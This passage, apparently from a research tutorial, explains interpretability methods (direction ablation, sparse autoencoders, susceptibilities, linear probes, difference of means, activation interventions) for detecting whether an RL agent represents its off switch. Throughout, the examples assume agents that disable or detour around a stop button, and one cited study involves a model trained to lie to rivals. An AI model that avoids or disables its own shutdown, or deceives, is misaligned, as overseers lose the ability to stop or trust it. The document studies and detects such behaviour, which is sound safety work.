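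### Removing the buzzsaw direction

To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the buzzsaw direction. In a separate copy of the agent, they did the same for the direction that responded to enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit each time it failed.

| Version tested | Failed at a buzzsaw | At an enemy moving left | At an enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
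|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. The agent therefore uses this direction specifically to avoid buzzsaws.

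But removing the direction did only about two-fifths as much damage as making the buzzsaws invisible, so some information about them must reach the later layers by another route, which the search had not found. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit, but they could not make the agent more than about 50 per cent blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities.

The same could happen with an off switch. If a researcher removes a "switch" direction and the agent still avoids the corridor half the time, a second record of the switch may be responsible. The CoinRun researchers could tell how much they had missed because they could make a buzzsaw invisible. A button's wiring is already invisible, so an equivalent test would hide every sign of whether the button works, such as a lamp or a technician disconnecting it.

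### The diversity hypothesis

The results of the search also depended on how the agent was trained. Hilton and colleagues used seven numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two of the researchers then independently judged how interpretable each agent's eight main directions were. The table shows averages over the agents, and the last column is also averaged over the judges.

| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
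|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretability rose with the agents' ability to handle new levels. The value function of an agent trained on 100 levels increased smoothly through each level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps remained. Its directions also responded to irrelevant background objects. The researchers describe these results as illustrative. The judges disagreed widely about some agents, rating one trained on 100 levels at 52.5 and 8.75 per cent, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear.

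Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of description, such as objects, if and only if its training environment varies enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the search found features for objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to have memorised particular colour combinations. The researchers consider the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also tried varying the graphics, but this did not improve feature visualisation, which suggests that the hypothesis needs refinement.

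If the hypothesis is right, the 2017 off-switch gridworld is a poor place to search for a representation of a switch. It has one layout, and its switch is armed at the start of every episode. An agent trained there may respond to the row of button symbols as a memorised pattern, without any feature that a person would call "the switch is disarmed". A better environment would independently vary where the button is, what it looks like and whether it works.

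### What is different about a switch

Hilton and colleagues left open how to interpret abstract features, such as relations between objects or anticipated events, and the hidden states of agents with memory. They asked whether any method based on generating examples would be enough. An off switch raises all of these difficulties. Whether it is armed depends on its wiring, which is a relation between objects. An interruption is an anticipated event, and the agent's memory may hold the only evidence of either.

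Suppose that a robot's network has a direction for "the button in this corridor works", and that working and broken buttons look alike. Feature visualisation could at best generate an image of a button, which would look the same whether or not the button worked. The real images that activated the direction most strongly would show corridors with buttons, so a researcher would probably label the direction just "button". The images that distinguish working buttons from broken ones might come from twenty steps earlier, when a technician was at the wall.

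If the button is out of view, the strongest examples may not show a button at all. Research on Sokoban agents suggests that images can mislead here. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes an attempt to predict the activity of 96 channels in a recurrent network that plays the game. Predictions based only on what was visible in the image had a correlation below 20 per cent with the activity of every channel. When the researchers added the future movements of the boxes and the agent, the correlation reached 66.4 per cent for the channels associated with box movements. The activity was also displaced by a few squares from the layout of the level, so overlaying the two would have shown a poor match. The researchers understood these channels because they thought to test future moves. For a switch, someone would have to think to test past events, such as a disconnection, and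 future ones, such as an interruption.

If a technician appears in one frame out of 10,000, a sample of 3,000 frames has only about a 26 per cent chance of including one that shows the technician. A larger sample helps only partly. Matrix factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so, as Hilton and colleagues note, unusual frames have little influence on the directions it produces. With only eight directions available, they will represent common features such as walls and shelves before something that matters once a week.

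Attribution also misses anything that does not contribute to the chosen output. A Q-learning agent may represent the switch but have no reason to use that representation in its value estimates, so attribution to those estimates would not reveal it. An agent with separate policy and value outputs may use the representation for one and not the other, so the researcher should examine both. In a recurrent network, attribution has to cover the memory carried over from earlier steps as well as the response to the current image.

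To adapt integrated gradients to an off switch, a researcher can start from the activations in a matching episode where the button is disconnected, rather than from zero. The attributions then add up to the difference that the connection makes to V. But the researcher has to know which episodes have a connected button, so this is no longer a search without labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

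The factorisation of the CoinRun agent produced a small number of directions. Sparse autoencoders can produce thousands, and researchers can train them on any activations, including those of a recurrent memory. A network represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes several quantities, and sparse autoencoders are designed to separate them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the example of a robot's gripper action, which is spread over several coordinates of a layer.

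The researcher first runs the agent for many episodes and saves the activation vector h from a chosen layer at each step. An encoder then computes a long list of non-negative numbers from each vector. In the version that *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies to a robot policy, the formula is

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

The list has 2,048 entries, called features. The autoencoder keeps the 64 largest and sets the others to zero, which gives a sparse list a. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from these few entries:

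ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² over all the saved vectors. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. Because only a few features can be active at a time, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations best if each feature corresponds to something that recurs in them. Other versions allow any number of active features but add a penalty for each. The researcher then looks at the situations in which a feature is active and tries to describe what they have in common.

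*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes with unknown labels, and notes that its list of features is not guaranteed to be complete. The training objective helps explain why a switch might be missing from the list. Suppose the sight of a technician adds a component of length 1 to the activations in one frame out of 1,000. Ignoring it adds only 0.001 to the autoencoder's average squared error. Ignoring a shelf that adds a component of the same length in one frame out of ten adds 0.1, so training will assign a feature to the shelf first. The error measures how much of the activations a feature accounts for, which may be very different from how much it affects the agent's decisions.

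One remedy is to include the agent's decisions in the training objective. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder with a second output, trained to predict the agent's preferences among its actions from the same sparse list. This encourages the autoencoder to keep a small component that changes the agent's choice of route, but not a representation of the switch that the agent doesn't use.

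### Sparse autoencoders on game-playing agents

The first results from game-playing agents are encouraging for visible situations. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) found some interpretable features in a deep Q network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, but also many "dead" features that never became active. An earlier student study by DuPlessie, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, describes one feature in an agent that plays Ms. Pacman. The feature was active in about one per cent of frames, consistently when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen. It made the agent more likely to continue or turn upwards and less likely to turn back.

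About 80 per cent of the 2,048 features in that study appeared dead over 1,000 test games. DuPlessie warns that some of them may become active only in states that those games never reached. A feature for an impending interruption could be among them if nobody pressed the button during the test. The study also found that features active in more than 10 per cent of frames, or in fewer than 0.1 per cent, are unlikely to be interpretable. A feature representing a switch could fall into either group. If the switch is armed in half of all episodes, a feature that tracks this throughout each episode will be active in about half of all frames. A feature that responds only to someone reaching for the button may be active in fewer than one frame in 1,000. A researcher who skips both groups to save time could overlook the switch even though the autoencoder had learned a feature for it.

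Sparse autoencoders may not be worth the trouble for small networks. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes using sparse autoencoders to search the agent's memory, which has 32 units (channels) for each square. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel. For features that predicted the agent's actions, the autoencoders scored on average 5.9 per cent lower than the channels on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For a small gridworld agent, it is probably better to look at individual units first.

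Chess is a better test for abstract features because a threat is an event that has not happened yet. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, and a similar tool for attention layers, which move information between squares. Three chess players rated each feature from 1 to 5 for how consistently it responded to the same thing. The transcoder features averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual units.

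The researchers also wrote a rule for each of several features and checked it against chess positions. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. Another feature was for squares where the opponent's queen threatened immediate checkmate. When this feature was active, the rule found such a threat 67 per cent of the time, but the feature was active for only 10 per cent of the threats the rule found. Lin and colleagues think that such low coverage is probably due to feature splitting, in which several narrower features divide up what a person would consider one concept. A forecast of interruption could split in the same way, with one feature for footsteps in the corridor and another for a hand near the button. Someone who found only the first feature and used it as an alarm would miss most forecasts of interruption.

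The same study shows what a search without labels can add. In one position, White could deliver checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and slightly preferred a different move, a pawn capture. The researchers traced which features affected the choice and found one that marked White's own pawn on g2, which seemed unrelated to the checkmate. When they removed that feature's contribution, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6 per cent. Few people would have thought to label that pawn in advance. An agent's record of its off switch might likewise depend on something nobody would think to label, such as the time since the last interruption.

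### Susceptibilities

These methods all examine activations. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how the network's weights would respond if the agent met certain situations more often in training. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the technique for language models.

The method uses regret, G(w), which is the difference between the best achievable average return and the return of an agent with weights w. The researchers sample many sets of weights close to the trained weights w*, with low-regret ones more likely. For each component C of the network, such as a single layer, and each starting state s, they compute

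χ = −Cov[δ_C(w)(G(w) − G(w*)), G_s(w) − G(w)]

The factor δ_C restricts the comparison to changes in the weights of C, and G_s is the regret in episodes that begin in s. The result, called a susceptibility, is positive if starting more episodes in s would increase the effective complexity of C, and negative if it would decrease it. Each starting state therefore has a list of susceptibilities, one per component. The network probably handles states with similar lists in similar ways. Labels are needed to interpret the resulting clusters of states, but not to compute the lists.

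Elliott and colleagues tried this on an agent that moves a mouse through an 11 × 11 grid to a piece of cheese. In 40 per cent of training episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. During training, the agent first moved up or left at random, then always went to the top left corner, and finally went to the cheese wherever it was. In the first phase its behaviour did not depend on the observation. Yet the susceptibilities already distinguished the starting states where this behaviour could reach the cheese from most of those where it could not.

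The exceptions were a few states in which the cheese lay next to the corner and the agent could not yet reach it. When the researchers left these states out of training, the share of agents that reached the final phase fell from 91.4 to 67.0 per cent. Leaving out a mirror-image set made no significant difference. So the method identified states that affected the agent's later learning before their effect was visible in its behaviour.

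It also found differences between agents that behaved alike. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, about 79 per cent of the agents had one or two directions of travel that the network appeared to handle specially, and these varied between training runs. When the researchers changed the activations to push each agent away from the cheese, the special directions were harder to disrupt. By the end of training, they were still harder to disrupt, but the susceptibilities identified them in only 2 of 97 agents, so a researcher who looked only at the final susceptibilities would have missed the difference.

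To apply the method to an off switch, a researcher could compare starting states with an armed switch to matching states with a disarmed one. If their susceptibilities differed, this would suggest that the network handles the two cases differently and show which layers are involved. The theory requires that an optimal policy always achieve the best possible outcome, not just the best average, which Elliott and colleagues say excludes most environments with randomness. The 2017 gridworld, where chance determines whether the agent is interrupted, appears to be excluded. The condition should hold in an environment where a lamp shows whether the switch is armed and an armed switch always stops the agent. The researchers have not tested the method on agents that cannot observe everything relevant, so whether it would work for a hidden switch is unclear.

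The underlying theory also suggests when to search. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that training should progress from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Roughly, after n episodes an idealised learner prefers the policy with the lowest value of nG + λ log n, where G is regret and λ measures complexity. In the lamp example, an agent that always disables its switch averages 38 points, and one that checks the lamp first averages 40. If checking is more complex, the learner should adopt it only once the two-point advantage, multiplied by n, outweighs the penalty for the extra complexity. Real training differs from this idealised process, but a researcher who examines an agent early in training may still miss a record of the switch's state that would develop later, so it is worth saving and searching copies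 from several points in training.

### From a candidate to a name

A search without labels produces candidates, but someone still has to establish what each represents. *Position* (2025) distinguishes a feature, which is the activation of a single unit in the autoencoder's hidden layer, from a concept, which people express in words. A feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of one concept. Training an autoencoder does not ensure that its features are interpretable, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that they are for robots. Automatic labelling does not yet solve this problem. Lin and colleagues report that language models struggle to describe chess features reliably, even when given the board and the squares where a feature is active.

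Plausible descriptions can also turn out to be useless. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers used sparse autoencoders to form hypotheses about language-model agents learning the board game Diplomacy. Only some of the hypotheses helped to predict anything, but adding information from those to an untrained agent's instructions raised its score by 14.2 per cent.

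Researchers often check candidates against facts they already know about the environment. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features trained on a chess network that imitates human players. Because a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features capture anything about chess, the researchers measured how well the best feature matched each of 93 labelled concepts. Work on event-grounded autoencoders does something similar with robots, scoring each feature against events extracted from recordings of the robot's behaviour. These events could include the robot halting when someone presses a button. But such a score would favour features that respond to the halt over features that represent an armed switch, which usually leads to no visible event.

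Suppose a search of the warehouse robot's network finds a feature that is active on most trips down the corridor. It might represent the button, the fact that the button works, or a long corridor with grey walls. To find out which, the researcher needs trips on which these three things vary separately.

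## Training probes to read the switch from an agent's activations

Researchers who control the warehouse simulator can produce such trips, and they know at every step whether the button works. They can label each step accordingly and train a probe on those labels. This method starts with a concept the researchers can already name.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe estimates the probability that the switch is armed from one weighted sum of the activations:

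p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the agent for many episodes, save the activations hᵢ at each step i, and attach a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the switch was armed and 0 if it was not. They then choose w and b to minimise

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The first part of the loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part penalises large probe weights, which encourages the probe to rely on only a few activations. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout. After training, the researchers measure how often the probe is right on states it has never seen. They treat the probe's weight vector, w, as a candidate for the direction that represents the switch.

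*Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a short survey of the field, gives the usual reason for preferring such a simple classifier. A probe with little capacity can't compute much, so if it succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation. Suppose a green lamp means "armed" in the east wing of the warehouse and "disarmed" in the west wing. A network might represent the colour and the wing in two separate directions and never combine them. A linear probe could then get at most three of the four combinations right. A probe with a hidden layer could get all four right by combining colour and wing itself, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the robot's network had combined them.

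### Labels that no image shows

A simulator stores the switch's state as a variable, so the label "armed" is available at every step, even when the button is out of view.

To train a probe to forecast interruption, researchers can label each recorded state by whether an interruption followed within k steps. These labels depend on what the agent did. A robot that always takes the detour is never stopped, so all its labels are 0 and the probe has no positive examples to learn from. If the robot takes the detour only sometimes, a probe could predict the label from the robot's choice of route alone.

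A counterfactual label avoids this problem because it can be computed even for a robot that never enters the corridor. At each step the researchers copy the complete state of the simulator, including the wiring and the people nearby. In the copy they force the robot down the corridor, note whether it is stopped, and then discard the copy. If the outcome depends on chance, they can run 20 copies with different random numbers. A state from which 11 of the 20 runs end in an interruption gets the label 0.55, and the probe becomes a linear regression that predicts this number.

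These labels often agree, so the data should include cases where they differ, such as a working button with nobody near it, or a power cut that stops the robot although the button is disconnected.

The simulator also contains facts that the agent cannot observe, such as the random draw that decides whether the agent is interrupted in the off-switch gridworld. Before the agent reaches the interruption cell, no probe should predict that draw better than chance. If one does, the label has probably leaked into the data, so training a probe on the draw is an easy way to check the whole procedure.

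### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

The best-known use of probes on a reinforcement learning agent is in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which looks for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. During play, a tree search refines these outputs, but the paper studies only the network.

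They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. For instance, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety. They drew positions from 100,000 recorded games and removed duplicates. For numerical concepts, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left between 50,363 and 100,000 positions for training.

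McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks of layers, and repeated this on copies of the network saved during a million training steps. The results showed when AlphaZero acquired the information and at what depth. Many concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the first ten or so blocks and then levelled off. For probes of whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move, accuracy rose through the whole network. This is probably the chess concept most like a forecast of interruption, since it concerns something the other side could do next.

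The study had three baselines. Probes on the raw input measured how much a linear readout could get from the board itself, and probes on the untrained network measured how much it could get from random weights. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. The first two baselines scored low for many concepts, so training must have made the information easier to read.

The researchers also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score had the largest errors. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network accounts for moves a little way ahead, while Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search. Someone probing for an off switch could also examine the largest errors, since they may show that the agent represents something slightly different from the label.

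The researchers also tested how the concepts related to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position by using them to predict its outcome estimate. Material had substantial weight in this prediction. Probes could read "imbalance", a Stockfish term for how combinations of pieces affect each other's worth, from the early layers, but it had almost no weight. McGrath and colleagues state that such methods show correlation, not causation. A later study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted new concepts from AlphaZero without labels and taught some of them to four leading grandmasters.

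A chess position shows everything needed to calculate any of these concepts, but a robot's current camera image may show nothing about how its off switch is wired. In that case, a probe on the image should score at chance, and if a probe on the robot's recurrent memory does better, the information must come from something the robot saw earlier.

### What else the probe might be reading

An armed switch usually lowers the reward an agent can expect. A network that estimates future reward may therefore have different activations in armed and disarmed states even if it does not represent the switch. Suppose the researchers have 1,000 states of each kind, distributed as follows.

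| | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | 900 | 100 |
| Disarmed | 100 | 900 |

A probe that uses only value, and predicts "armed" whenever value is low, is correct for 1,800 of 2,000 states, or 90 per cent. To match the states on value, the researchers keep 100 from each cell of the table. The same probe is then correct for 200 of the 400 remaining states (the armed states with low value and the disarmed states with high value), so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A probe that reads the switch keeps its accuracy. If accuracy falls only part of the way, for instance to 70 per cent, the probe probably relies on both value and the switch.

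The severity of this confound depends on the agent. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent that always takes the direct route has a large difference in value, averaging −29 points when the switch is armed and 42 when it is not. An agent that disables the switch loses only the four points for the detour. Q-learning that updates on executed actions should estimate the same value whether or not the switch is armed, so a probe that finds the switch in such an agent is unlikely to be reading value.

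Position can confound a probe just as badly. In that gridworld the switch is armed until the agent presses the button, and A2C presses it on every trip. Of the 12 steps on its route, three begin with the switch armed and nine with it disarmed. The agent visits only two of the route's cells both before and after the press, so a probe that reads only position gets ten of the 12 steps right. A probe on one of the last layers may also read the agent's next action instead of the switch, since an agent that responds to the switch will often move differently when the switch is armed.

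If two labels agree in every training example, more data does not help show which one a probe reads. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with language models playing a game. The instructions give the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either.

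Jayabahu tested such a probe on a model that had learned through reward to lie to rivals on every test trial. The probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe averaged 0.006 over three training runs, so it ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole improvement. For the robot, "armed" and "low value" are aliased in the same way if every armed switch in the training data reduces its reward and nothing else does.

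### Building states that separate the switch from its companions

Selecting states from ordinary episodes, as in the table, only partly solves the problem. The few armed states with high value may all be near the goal, and then matching on value introduces a difference in position. Building the states deliberately gives more control.

The simplest method is to save the simulator partway through an episode and make a matched pair of copies that differ only in whether the button is connected, with a lamp showing which. If the robot has a memory, the researchers can instead show it a technician who disconnects the button in one copy and dusts it in the other. They then force the same actions in both copies so that the two camera images are identical twenty steps later. Any remaining difference in the activations comes from the robot's memory of the technician.

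That difference could still mean "the technician pulled a cable" rather than "the button does not work". To tell these apart, the researchers can train the probe on episodes in which a lamp reveals the state of the switch and test it on episodes in which only the technician's actions reveal it. If the probe transfers, it is detecting something the two signs have in common. That could be value, so the researchers still need a value control.

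To test whether a probe reads the switch itself, the researchers could add a hazard that lowers the agent's return as much as an interruption does. An armed switch in the gridworld stops the agent half the time, and each stop loses it 142 points. In some corridors where the switch is disarmed, the researchers could place an oil patch that also loses the agent 142 points half the time. Both kinds of corridor then have an average return of −29. If the button that disables the switch also clears the oil, the best route is the same too. A probe that labels the oil corridors "armed" is reading danger or value. Since a trained agent may misjudge the true returns, the researchers should also check that the network's value estimates match for the two kinds of corridor.

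Decoys help prevent a probe from relying on the off switch's appearance. A decoy might be an identical red button that controls the lights, with a small sign that lets the robot distinguish it from the real one. Randomising the colour, shape and position of the real button between episodes also helps. A probe that depends on redness will then fail in training, when the failure is easy to notice.

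Consecutive frames of an episode are nearly identical, so if frame 40 is in the training set and frame 41 is in the test set, the probe can succeed by memorizing the training frames. Putting each episode entirely in one set is better, but Jayabahu points out that a random split of episodes still does not show that a probe works on independently designed cases. For a robot, this means testing on floor plans that were not used to train the probe. The researchers should also use the same probe for every floor plan. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of 14 versions of a model's instructions, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single probe trained on a reference version, they ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, so much of the apparent variation came from retraining.

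Accuracy can also mislead when interruptions are rare. If interruptions follow only one state in fifty, a probe that never predicts one is 98 per cent accurate but useless. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that decides when to speak in a group conversation. Only about 13 per cent of its examples called for the assistant to speak, so a probe that always answered "stay silent" would be right about 87 per cent of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by using equal numbers of each class or a measure such as AUROC.

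### Untrained networks and control tasks

Even with well-designed states, a high score may owe more to the probe than to the agent's training. The baselines in the AlphaZero study are a good start, and an untrained network can be a surprisingly strong baseline. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo, a language network. Probes on its second layer were right for 96.6 per cent of words, compared with 96.3 per cent when they replaced ELMo's trained recurrent layers with random ones. An untrained recurrent network will often carry some trace of earlier input, so a probe may also find traces of the technician in a robot with random weights.

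Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a part of speech chosen at random and used it wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these random labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

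| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any set of labels. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to restrain the network, did not reliably do so.

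For an off switch, the natural equivalent of a word is a grid cell. Every visit to a cell gets the same random label, so a probe that does well must be reading position. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to such control tasks because a real label can depend on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always gets the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise. The same objection applies to switches, since the switch can be armed on one visit to a cell and disarmed on another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes the intermediate steps of language models' reasoning, adds a second control that shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. A gridworld version would shuffle "armed" and "disarmed" among visits to the same cell. If a probe trained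 on the real labels does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it has learned only how often the switch is armed when the agent is in each cell.

A probe can have high selectivity without reading the off switch. The probe in the example above that reads only value would do so, because it scores 90 per cent on the real labels and would do badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but this test is too lenient for an off switch. Control tasks detect memorisation, so value-matched states are still needed to rule out probes that read only value.

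### The difference of means

Researchers can also obtain a direction without training a classifier. They average the activations over armed states, average them over disarmed states, and subtract:

d = mean(h | armed) − mean(h | disarmed)

The probe classifies a new state by comparing d · h with the value halfway between the two averages. It needs no tuning, and a few hundred examples may be enough.

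This direction, d, includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose the network represents value along a direction u, with +1 for high value and −1 for low. In the table of 2,000 states, the armed states average −0.8 along u and the disarmed states +0.8, so d contains −1.6u in addition to any component for the switch. With value-matched states, both averages are 0 and the u component disappears. Matched pairs work especially well with this method because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels exactly.

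A trained probe often classifies better than the difference of means because it can rely less on activations that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. It may also give weight to activations that contain no information about the switch, because they help cancel noise in others. Its w is then a good detector but a poor description of how the activations change when the switch is armed. The difference of means describes that change directly, so it is a natural choice for editing the activations later. It fails if the switch's effect has opposite signs in different situations, as with the lamp in the two wings, because the changes average to zero.

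### When the agent is wrong about the switch

So far the labels have recorded the true state of the switch, but the agent's decisions can depend only on what it has observed. The simulator could sometimes stage a false disconnection, in which the technician appears to pull the cable but the button still works. If the robot represents the switch, its activations should then encode "disarmed", and a probe trained on episodes without false disconnections should output "disarmed" even though the button works.

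The apparent and true states agree in every honest episode, so those episodes can't show which of the two a probe reads. In the staged episodes the states are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs against them must add up to one on a test set of false connections and false disconnections, as Jayabahu shows for any pair of opposite labels. A probe that scores 0.05 against the true state scores 0.95 against the apparent one, which is what one would expect if the robot had been fooled, even though 0.05 would look like a failure out of context.

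A probe that merely detects the technician's gesture would make the same errors, so spontaneous mistakes are more revealing. On some trips the robot may have seen a real disconnection and then lost track of it. If the probe outputs "armed" on those trips, and those are the trips on which the robot takes an unnecessary detour, the probe follows the robot's own record more closely than it follows the wiring or the evidence. This would partly meet Harding's criterion that a representation can be mistaken. The researchers would need to apply the probe before the route becomes apparent, because otherwise it could be detecting the robot's decision to turn.

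### Decodable information that the network does not use

A probe could pass all of these tests even if the switch played no part in the agent's decisions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that networks can keep information they have no use for. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on examples whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in those examples, so it could not help with the task. When they probed these networks using sentences in both past and present, they could still read the tense.

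In one type of recurrent network, the probe was right 82.79 per cent of the time, compared with 82.93 per cent in a network trained on the same quantity of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Much of the information came from the initial word vectors, which already reflected a large amount of other text. With random initial vectors, the two figures fell to 63.07 and 63.75 per cent, still above chance and nearly equal.

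Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task to ensure that the probed information was useless to the network. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information, which suggests that a probe's success is more informative for a small agent than for a large one. An agent built on a pretrained vision or language model may encode buttons and switches even if its training as an agent gave it no reason to.

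The same design would work for an off switch. Researchers could train a second robot in the same warehouse but restore any reward it lost to interruptions, so that the state of the switch made no difference to its return. If a probe could detect "armed" as accurately from the second robot's activations as from the first's, the probe's accuracy on the first robot would not be evidence that the first robot used the information.

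Such comparisons show which information was useful to a network during training, but they give only indirect evidence of what the network uses. Recent studies have therefore altered the activations directly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes and abstract pattern puzzles. Linear probes could read many facts about the tasks from the activations, but the directions the probes found were no more important to the computation than random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing the features most closely aligned with a probe changed the probe's answers considerably but the model's behaviour much less.

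A representation can also affect decisions even when a probe reads it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations corresponding to the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Similarly, a robot's decisions might depend on activations from which a linear probe can barely read the state of the robot's off switch.

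## Intervening on the representation to see whether decisions change

Researchers can test whether the robot's route depends on its representation of the stop button by changing the representation and checking whether the route changes. They keep the weights and the camera image the same, alter the activations partway through the network's computation, and let the remaining layers run. If the robot then chooses a different route, something in the altered activations affected its choice. Removing the buzzsaw direction from the CoinRun agent was a test of this kind.

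Researchers can remove part of the activations, replace it with the same part from another run, or add to it. Different interventions test whether a representation is necessary for a behaviour, meaning the behaviour stops without it, or sufficient, meaning that supplying it produces the behaviour while everything else stays the same. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat adding a direction as a test of sufficiency and removing it as evidence of necessity.

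### Removing a direction

Ablation by projection requires a trained agent, a set of states, and a candidate direction v, scaled to length 1. The direction might come from a probe or from a difference of means. At the chosen layer, researchers replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (v · h)v

The product v · h measures how far h extends along v, so subtracting (v · h)v removes the part of h along v and leaves the part at right angles to v unchanged. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then v · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), so v · h′ = 0.

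The researchers then compare how often the robot takes the detour with and without the subtraction, separately for armed and disarmed buttons. Suppose the intact robot takes the detour on 90 per cent of trips when the button is armed and on 10 per cent when it is not. If its choice depends on v, subtracting v should bring these two rates together. If both rates instead fall by ten points, the gap is still 80 points, so the subtraction has made the corridor more attractive whether or not the button is armed, but the robot still responds to the switch.

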